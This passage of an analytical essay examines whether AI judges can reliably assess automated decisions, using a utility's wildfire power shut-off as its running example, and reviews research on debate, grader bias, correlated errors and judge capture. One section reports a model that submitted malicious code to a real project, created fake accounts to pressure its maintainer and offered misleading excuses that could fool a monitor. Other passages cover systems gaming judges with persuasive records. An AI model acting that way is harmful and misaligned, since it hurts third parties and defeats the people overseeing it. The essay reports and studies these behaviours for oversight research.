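Since the judge's range includes 0.5%, a small change in the evidence could reverse its answer on whether the fire risk was above 0.5%. The parties would do better to ask whether a competent system could have thought so, because that answer is less sensitive to such changes and the question is closer to what prudence means.

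In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that the two debaters will be equally capable or that one of them will be truthful. They show that a single AI can prove its result to a weaker checker if the result would still hold despite a small share of errors, because the checker can then test a few parts at random. The utility's system could present its calculation to an AI judge this way, without an opponent.

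It is also uncertain whether AI systems can learn to debate well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising stronger AI should centre on learning. Debate may help a human judge more than a weak AI judge, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can disclose information they should not. For a utility, this might include weak points in the grid, so the judge might have to keep part of the transcript secret.

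### Applying the standard

The judge can now apply the standard, starting with any fixed limits. PG&E considers a shut-off only when several minimum conditions are met, including sustained wind above 19 miles an hour and relative humidity below 30%. If the acting system's instructions set similar limits, an ordinary program could check the stored readings against them. The result would be correct unless the readings or the program contained an error, which an independent copy of either might reveal. Meeting the limits doesn't make a shut-off prudent, though, and PG&E says no single threshold requires one.

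Other parts of the standard need interpretation. A language model could grade the decision against written criteria, such as whether the system used the latest forecast or considered a less drastic measure. In May 2026, for example, PG&E considered clearing more vegetation and disabling the devices that automatically restore power after a fault, but decided that these measures would not reduce the risk enough. The model would check whether the record contains evidence for that conclusion.

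*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that a grader without an exact check can judge quality only approximately. Choosing outputs by their grades improves average quality but does not guarantee that any one output is correct. The judge should not rely on a grade that changes when somebody rewords the criteria or submits the same record again.

The final comparison is between the expected cost of a fire and the cost of the outage.

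| Estimate | Fire risk | Expected fire damage if the line stays live | Expected gain from cutting the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's lowest | 0.4% | $2.0 million | −$0.5 million |
| Break-even point | 0.5% | $2.5 million | $0 |
| Acting system's | 0.8% | $4.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Judge's highest | 0.9% | $4.5 million | $2.0 million |

Competent models produce a range of estimates from the same data, and part of that range is below 0.5%, so the judge cannot be sure that cutting the power was the better choice. But it was the better choice across most of the range, including at the system's own estimate of 0.8%. If the rest of the record shows reasonable care, the judge should find that the decision was prudent.

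The absence of a fire doesn't change this. At a risk of 0.8%, a live line would start a fire on only about 1 such day in 125, so even a prudent shut-off usually wouldn't prevent a fire.

The same range could support leaving the power on. If another system had carefully estimated the risk at 0.45%, leaving the line live would also have been prudent. But a system that estimated 0.8% and left the line live would have acted against its own estimate and would need a good explanation.

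The finding also depends on the cost of the outage, so the judge has to check the costs as carefully as the risk. The Manhattan Institute's *Playing with Fire* argues that shut-offs are cheap insurance for a utility, because they reduce its liability for fires and cost it only lost sales. If the system had counted only $250,000 in lost sales, it would have cut the power at any risk above 0.05%. If the true cost to customers were $5 million, the break-even point would be 1%, which is higher than any risk in the judge's range.

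PG&E makes a similar comparison. It divides the benefit of a shut-off by its harm and looks for a ratio above one. All 31 circuits in the May 2026 shut-off passed. The invented system's ratio is 1.6, and the judge's range for it is 0.8 to 1.8. PG&E's formula is more complicated because it gives extra weight to rare disasters. A judge would have to decide whether that weight was reasonable, which is partly a question of values.

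### If 200 weather stations were offline

Now suppose that 200 weather stations were offline when the system made its decision, and it calculated 0.8% as if its data were complete. On a network the size of PG&E's, 200 stations would be about 12% of the total, but their location matters more than their number. If they were all far from the line and had no effect on the forecast there, the decision would still be prudent, although the judge should report the fault.

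If the missing stations were the ones closest to the line, the judge would have to repeat its estimate without them. Suppose its range widens to between 0.2% and 1.2%. Cutting the power might still be defensible, because a fire would cost 200 times as much as the outage and a careful system might choose caution when it could not measure the wind. But this system had not noticed that any stations were missing, so the judge should find that the system reached a defensible decision carelessly.

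The shut-off itself becomes imprudent if the system could easily have obtained better information. A competent system might have noticed the gap and used readings from a neighbouring network, which showed light wind. If the judge's range for the probability of a fire with those readings is 0.1% to 0.3%, the expected fire damage is only $0.5 million to $1.5 million, which is less than the outage's $2.5 million cost.

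The judge can test how much the gap mattered by filling in a range of plausible winds for the missing stations and rerunning the acting system. If the estimate stays above 0.5% every time, the gap probably did not change the decision. The judge must not use readings that the stations stored and sent after the connection returned, because nobody could have had them in time. It should also distinguish the system's failure to notice the gap from the utility's failure to repair the stations, because different people may be responsible.

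### Reasons, confidence and appeal

The judge then has to explain its finding. Since a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, each important reason should cite a reading or calculation that someone else can check. The explanation should also answer the losing side's best argument.

An AI judge might cite evidence that does not exist or does not support its point. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren checked for this when they tested Arbitrus, the AI arbitrator they built, on 100 invented disputes (*We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, 2025). They reported no hallucinations and two ungrounded sources. Such a check can catch false citations, but it can miss bad reasoning from real evidence.

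The judge should also report its confidence, but a figure such as 85% alone would be hard to test. A weather forecaster can compare predictions with what happened, but whether a fire occurs does not show whether a finding of prudence was right. It would be more useful for the judge to state what would change its finding. In the power-line case, an outage cost above $4.5 million would make the shut-off a bad choice throughout the judge's range.

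The losing side needs a way to appeal. Members of the public can already comment on PG&E's shut-off reports to the CPUC, but a customer who disputes an AI judge's finding should also be able to submit new evidence, question the list of knowable facts and ask a person to review the finding. Running the same judge on the same record again would probably give the same answer. A reversal rate close to zero would be a warning sign, especially if independent reviewers disagreed with some of the findings.

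### When is checking easier than deciding?

This procedure makes sense only if an AI judge can check a decision more reliably than the acting system can make it. Checking is often easier because it requires less searching. A utility that can switch 1,000 lines on or off has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible shut-off plans, but a judge has to examine only the plan the system chose, and can quickly confirm that it keeps every hospital connected. Proving that no better plan existed could require as much searching as the original decision. Showing that the plan was prudent is easier, since a prudent plan has to be reasonable but not necessarily the best.

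The judge also has more time. The acting system may have minutes to decide, while the judge can spend days running slower models.

Checking work is often easier for AI models than doing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to recognising a name on a list, which is easier than remembering it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult mathematical problems and then check their own solutions. Each model was right about a larger share of steps when checking than when solving. But a mathematical step is either valid or invalid, whereas careful people can disagree about whether a decision was prudent.

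Making a decision is sometimes easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has many correct answers, it may be easy to produce one but hard to tell whether somebody else's is correct. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but much harder to tell whether two large networks with the same number of links have the same structure. Likewise, a shut-off system can easily make a sound decision on a very windy or very calm day, but a judge will mostly see disputes about the days in between.

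*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims take as much expertise to detect as it takes to produce the right answer. The claim that a line had a 0.8% chance of starting a fire, if false, is probably one of them. The judge can check the multiplication instantly, but it needs a fire model about as good as the acting system's to assess the three probabilities.

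A judge may also become less reliable once developers train their systems to satisfy it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a good checker should be accurate, inexpensive to run and hard to fool, even for a system trained to exploit it. It argues that such checkers exist only in areas with formal rules, such as mathematical proofs and games, and that language-model judges fail when systems are trained hard enough against them. A shut-off system trained to have its decisions found prudent might learn to write more persuasive records without making better decisions. One sign would be a rising share of favourable findings while the system's outage forecasts, which engineers can compare with real outages, do not improve.

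## How accurate are AI systems as judges?

Researchers have tested AI systems on legal cases, questions of reasonableness, grading other models' work and forecasting. Judging whether a decision was prudent involves all four. Apparently nobody has yet tested an AI judge on real automated decisions with a known correct answer.

### Cases already put to professional judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The legal question was whether a military chief who had supplied an army that committed atrocities could be guilty of aiding those crimes without having specifically directed his help towards them.

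The case came in four versions. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant either was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation or had mocked the tribunal. Only the precedent was legally relevant, not the defendant's character.

GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. Its rulings shifted with the precedent but not with the defendant's character, while the judges' rulings did the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. About 91% of the students and about 40% of the judges did the same. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision, a mistake GPT-4o never made. However, the judges had only an hour, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full text was too long for it.

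Posner and Saran doubt that anyone can know whether GPT-4o was the better judge, because there is no objective standard for the right decision in such a case. A judge who departs from precedent may be biased, or may be avoiding an unjust result that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee. Many legal scholars think that good judging requires some departures of the second kind. Posner and Saran lean towards thinking GPT-4o was worse, because it decided like the students and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. But their argument depends on experience improving decisions in this kind of case, which the experiment did not test.

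Models other than GPT-4o showed the same result. In 12 of 14 reruns, most of them on newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, in which a passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car crash. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Half the cases were set in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half were set in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favours the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran took this to be the state where both parties lived.

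By the designers' definition, GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges had followed it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, and the weakest models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, scored 50%. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the shared home state every time, which was always correct under the standard but never under the rule, so an average score can hide consistent failure on one type of case.

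Many of the human judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more often under the standard than under the rule. Posner and Saran are not sure that this was an error, since South Dakota's standard lets a judge weigh other connections, such as where the injured person received treatment. If it was not, GPT-5 got its perfect score partly by treating a flexible standard as a fixed rule. This would be a serious flaw in an AI judge of prudence, which is also a flexible standard.

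### Do models and people agree on what is reasonable?

The closest test of a prudence standard compares models with ordinary people. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies 25 questions. Each answer was a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times.

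Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly tracked people's judgements. The typical answers were fairly close on most questions, such as how long a building project could overrun and how many inappropriate comments a colleague could make before someone should report them. But the overall pattern of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of the gaps were large.

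| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

In all five rows, the models' answers were more favorable to the government or to companies. The researchers had not designed the questions to detect such a bias, so they treat this finding as preliminary. If the bias is real, an AI judge might be more lenient than a jury toward a utility, especially in a dispute about how much the utility should have spent on safety. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated.

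The models disagreed with one another much less than people did. Nearly all of them said that reasonable notice from a landlord was 24 hours. That may be a sensible default, but a landlord with a burst pipe needs to enter at once. An AI judge that always read "reasonable notice" as "24 hours" would be predictable, but it would be wrong in the cases that a flexible standard exists to handle.

The study has three limits as a test of prudence. The questions gave no facts, so the models never had to apply a standard to a particular case. The instructions told the models not to reason before answering, and the newest model dated from 2025. Finally, popular opinion does not settle which answer is correct. For example, whether a utility should have cut the power at 12:30 depends on fire science as well as on what people find acceptable.

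Models can also reproduce how people reason about negligence. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reran three published studies of lay judgement with language models, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When assessing negligence, the models gave more weight to social conformity than to costs and benefits, as people had. This matches how juries think, but textbooks teach that costs and benefits matter more. An AI judge that reasons this way might excuse a utility for doing what other utilities do, even if the expected fire damage was far greater than the cost of an outage.

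### Biases in grading

An AI judge may have to grade a decision or a debater's argument produced by another model, or even by a copy of itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them.

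To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. The bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see which model wrote each answer, so hiding the names did not help. The models were presumably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or reasoning.

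Some apparent self-preference may be ordinary error, because a model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to make the same mistake when it grades the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing models with others of similar ability. On one set of mathematics problems, the measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.76%. On a broad multiple-choice test, however, most of the 11 models still showed a clear preference for their own answers. The cause makes little difference to someone harmed by a bad decision, since a judge built on the same model as the acting system could miss the mistake either way.

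Other biases have changed quickly. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges pairs of answers, one known to be better, and then changed something that should not matter. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024. For five language models from 2026, it changed at most 6 in 100.

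The effect of length depends on what the extra words contain. The 2026 models in that experiment marked down answers that the researchers had padded, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. But in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. Longer medical answers may have been more complete, which was one of the grading criteria, or the judges may have mistaken length for quality. The physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is too early to tell.

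Tone and citations still affect current models. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. At the median, they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models. When the better answer had an emotional tone, such as anger or cheerfulness, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The tone also reversed verdicts these models had given with high confidence. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. A judge that works mainly from readings and timestamps would be less affected by tone than one that reads a utility's written account of events.

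A judge that gathers its own evidence can still be misled. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked whether another system had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from a supposed expert, and it marked the move as failed despite what it had confirmed. A regulator that sent an AI judge its preliminary view of a shut-off could influence the finding in the same way.

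There is less evidence on hindsight, which matters most for prudence. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested whether language models learn the wrong lesson when a sound decision fails by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the outcome, and a fresh session of the same model read it before choosing between two tools. Adding a three-sentence note about decision quality to the instructions for writing the lesson cut the rate of choosing the worse tool after such a failure to 7.5%. This suggests clear instructions can limit the effect of bad luck. But choosing a tool is much simpler than ruling on a wildfire, and the models were learning from decisions rather than judging them for someone else.

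The most worrying result concerns decisions rather than written answers. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared several systems that decide when to intervene in a developing situation. An AI judge ranked the system whose decisions led to the worst results highest. That system intervened too often, but explained its decisions fluently and confidently. A comparable system at a utility would cut the power unnecessarily and write an impressive report each time. However, the experiment measured results against a simulation, and the paper says that others need to repeat it with different judges and real outcomes.

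### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Debate is meant to help a judge that knows less than the debaters, and early experiments suggested that it can. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Without help, human judges were right 60% of the time and AI judges 48%. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. With consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one answer, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

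These gains came partly from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not see. A judge of a shut-off would have the whole record, so its problem would be understanding the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly.

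Training the debaters can also make judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain of 4 percentage points. But skilled debaters may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as they did in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

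Researchers have more recently begun to explain when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

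The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a regulator could check both conditions before relying on a debate. A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, so later rounds of rebuttal may not be worth running.

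When the critic helped, the judge approved bad solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many good ones as before. If the same held for prudence, debate would mainly help a judge catch careless decisions. However, Elasky and colleagues used problems whose answers a computer could verify.

People may benefit more from debate than AI judges do, but they start from lower accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and about half of them began with a mistaken belief about it. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only slightly better than guessing. When several people's votes were combined, with some counting for more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8%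 to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been due to chance.

### Forecasting

Prudent decisions depend on probabilities, so a judge has to estimate risks well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) found that professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the best bots, a difference that was not statistically significant.

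Forecasting tournaments use questions whose answers are soon known, so the organisers can score every forecast. An estimate of the risk that one power line will start a fire is much harder to score. Suppose the acting system puts the risk on a certain kind of day at 0.8% and the judge puts it at 0.4%. If the line stayed live on 1,000 such days, the expected number of fires would be eight by the acting system's estimate and four by the judge's. Six fires would be about equally likely under either estimate, so even 1,000 days of data might not show which was right. Skill at forecasting world events makes an AI judge's estimate more credible, but does not show that the judge can distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 0.8% risk.

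### The missing test

To test an AI judge's accuracy, we need decisions that we already know were prudent or imprudent. We can't tell this from outcomes alone, because careful decisions sometimes end badly. Past rulings by courts and regulators could tell us, but Posner and Saran warn that a model's training data may include published rulings. These rulings also mostly concern decisions made by people rather than automated systems, and some of them may be wrong.

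Researchers could instead create test cases with known answers. They could take a well-tested shut-off system and corrupt the inputs to some of its decisions, for example by giving it a six-hour-old forecast or disconnecting the nearest weather stations. The judge would receive the records of all the decisions without being told which ones had corrupted inputs.

This test would measure how often the judge catches a careless decision and how often it condemns a sound one. It would work best for clear faults. For close calls, the researchers would need a panel of engineers who did not know the outcome, and the engineers might disagree. The test would also miss any kind of fault the researchers had not thought of.

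### False alarms

Even a judge that catches most bad decisions and rarely flags sound ones could be wrong about most of the decisions it flags. Suppose that 2% of a million decisions are imprudent, and that the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It would then flag 18,000 imprudent decisions and 49,000 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprudent decisions | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
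| Prudent decisions | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags are right, or about 27%. The false alarms outnumber the real faults because there are 49 times as many sound decisions as imprudent ones. In general, if a share *p* of decisions is imprudent, and the judge catches a share *c* of those and flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of its flags that are right is

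*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If only 0.1% of decisions were imprudent, the same judge would be right about fewer than 2% of its flags.

People would struggle to check 67,000 flags. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 5,600 hours, or a day's work for roughly 700 people. Reviewing all one million decisions at that pace would take far more people, 10,400, but five minutes is hardly enough to judge whether a decision was prudent. At an hour each, the flags alone would take about 8,400 people a day.

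Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more faults. If the judge caught every imprudent decision but still flagged 5% of the sound ones, only 29% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged just 0.2% of sound decisions, about 90% of its flags would be right, and it would raise about 20,000 of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.2% would require testing the judge on about 1,500 sound decisions without a single false flag.

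The judge is more useful for clearing decisions. About 99.8% of the 933,000 decisions it clears are prudent, compared with 98% of all decisions. But the other 2,000 it clears are imprudent. People would probably never review them, and one of them might start a major fire.

The same judge would do much better if it ruled only on disputes. Suppose people contest 1,000 decisions, of which 30% are imprudent. The judge would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 35, so about 89% of its flags would be right. But disputed decisions are probably harder to judge. If the judge caught only 75% of the imprudent ones and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest, about 62% of its flags would be right, and the other 38% would fall on operators who had done nothing wrong.

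## Who would check the AI judge?

If people cannot follow how a shut-off system decides, they may not be able to follow how its judge decides either. A second judge could check the first, but then somebody would have to check the second. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) argues that such endless chains are inevitable when we neither know the right answers nor trust the experts who supply them.

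The Etzionis argue in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that the people who build and use AI systems should have the last word, because they are responsible for those systems. In a dispute about a power line, this would put the utility and its suppliers in charge of the judge, although they have the most to lose from a finding of carelessness. Also, an off-switch is useful only to someone who can tell that the judge has gone wrong.

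### Where the chain can end

People can measure how often a judge is wrong without understanding how it reasons. An airport can test a sniffer dog by hiding explosives in some suitcases, even though nobody can follow how the dog recognises the smell. A regulator could likewise give an AI judge decisions already known to be careless or sound and count its mistakes, and because the answers are known, the regulator would not need another judge to check the first.

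Those answers have to come from outside the decision record. Suppose the record shows that the shut-off system used a 6 a.m. forecast, labeled the latest available. If the weather service had issued a newer one, the system was careless, but the record would look the same. A judge that reads only the record must give the same ruling in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the general point in *The Ineliminable Anchor* and add that more monitors reading the same record cannot resolve the ambiguity. In this example, checking the weather service's archive would resolve it.

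The regress is therefore not fatal where such evidence exists. It is a much bigger problem in disputes over whether the risk of fire was 0.4% or 0.8%, because no archive contains the answer.

Even then, disagreement between judges provides some information. Suppose two judges review the same 1,000 decisions and disagree about 150. Exactly one judge is wrong each time they disagree, so together they have made at least 150 mistakes, and one of them has made at least 75. Corrada-Emmanuel applied similar logic to 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by a group of researchers. The totals alone proved that at least one grader was right no more than half the time on at least one type of answer. This method cannot show which grader is wrong, and it misses any mistake they both make.

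### Shared error

Suppose that 2% of an acting system's decisions are careless. If an independent judge misses 10% of those, 0.2% of all decisions are careless and undetected, or 2,000 in a million. If the judge misses 60% because its developer trained it on data similar to the acting system's, the figure rises to 1.2%, or 12,000 in a million.

A judge that misses 60% of careless decisions could still do well in an ordinary test. Suppose 56% of those decisions come from a blind spot shared by the judge and the system it checks. If the judge misses all of these and 10% of the rest, it misses about 60% overall. But it would catch 90% of the faults in a test that included only other kinds.

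Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are usually right, so the measure allows for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent, which gives a similarity score of zero. If they agree on 91%, the score is 0.5, because the extra 9 percentage points are half of the 18 between 82% and full agreement.

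Nine AI judges, working without an answer key, then marked answers from 39 models. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in the models' accuracy explained some of this, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and only 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

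Choosing more capable models may make the problem worse. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. When models were used as judges, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. These experiments used multiple-choice questions and résumés, so they do not show how often a shut-off system and its judge would make the same mistakes.

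### Judges from different developers

A second judge is very valuable if the judges make independent mistakes. The table shows the share of all decisions that are careless but still go through when every judge must approve them. It uses the same invented figures and assumes that the shared blind spot affects both judges.

| | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.2% | 0.02% |
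| Shared blind spot | 1.2% | 1.12% |

Recent measurements suggest that language models are closer to the second row. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges they are worth is

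*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% together. When all nine judges on the panel gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

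Using a different kind of model to check the judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a typed decision model. On the verdicts Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language models made the same mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. The paper counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the human raters' verdict. Most of the judges marked more harshly than the raters, so some of the overlap may reflect a different marking convention.

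For a power line, using different evidence is probably more important than using judges from different developers. Like comparators, judges from rival companies may rely on the same fire-spread model. Reed and colleagues describe a similar risk in finance, where firms increasingly share models, cloud platforms and data sources. A second judge would add more if it used another fire model and weather readings from another network.

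### Separating the judge from the actor

A model may condemn an action that it would take itself. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the testing, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

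Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued attacking in every run, but when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models tested often showed this inconsistency.

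This is a reason to have a separate system, or at least a fresh session of the model, make the ruling. A judge with no task to finish may give more weight to the harm. But the size of the effect depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

The judge should also examine the evidence before it reads the acting system's reasons. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file did not show that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such bad reasoning can mislead a monitor. They cite Anthropic's analysis of another incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have accepted the model's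 excuse.

### Who builds, pays for and updates the judge?

A judge that makes few mistakes in a laboratory may still be captured, meaning it serves the party it is supposed to check. Payment can cause this, as it did among human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers changed the market to reward accurate reports, auditors told the truth more often and the plants reduced their pollution.

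If utilities could choose their own AI judge, a supplier with a strict one would lose customers. The regulator could instead choose the judge and charge every utility a share of the cost, or run a judge of its own. Reed and colleagues cite the Mills Review's recommendation that Britain's financial regulator develop AI agents to supervise firms.

Updates to the judge need the same protection, because a supplier could make it more lenient by changing its instructions or training data, perhaps without meaning to. Before accepting a new version, the regulator could run it on a fixed set of old cases and examine every ruling that changed. The utility should have no say in when the judge is updated, or it could delay a stricter version until after a disputed shut-off.

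The utility might also tune its own system to get past the judge. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of approving any one account of a careless decision. If the utility can test ten accounts and submit one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The ten attempts would not be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A utility still needs to know the standard it has to meet, so the regulator could publish the criteria and offer a practice judge built on a different model. The judge that makes the rulings would accept only the record stored at the time of the decision.

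An independent checker is of little use unless it is guaranteed access to what it checks. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. Similarly, a utility should not be able to choose which of its decisions go to the judge.

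Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes in an internal one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring but weak evidence, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16.

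### Testing the judge while it works

A regulator could keep testing the judge by planting records with known faults among its ordinary work. If the judge caught 90 of 100, its miss rate on faults like these would probably be between 5% and 18%. The planted records have to look real, because AI models can behave differently when they suspect a test. They should also include the acting system's own past mistakes, because invented faults may not test the blind spot it shares with the judge. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses deliberately corrupted factual claims to find where panels of AI judges tend to agree on a wrong answer, then sends high-risk approvals to be checked against outside evidence. A regulator could add a similar check if the planted records showed that its judge often overlooked, say, outdated forecasts.

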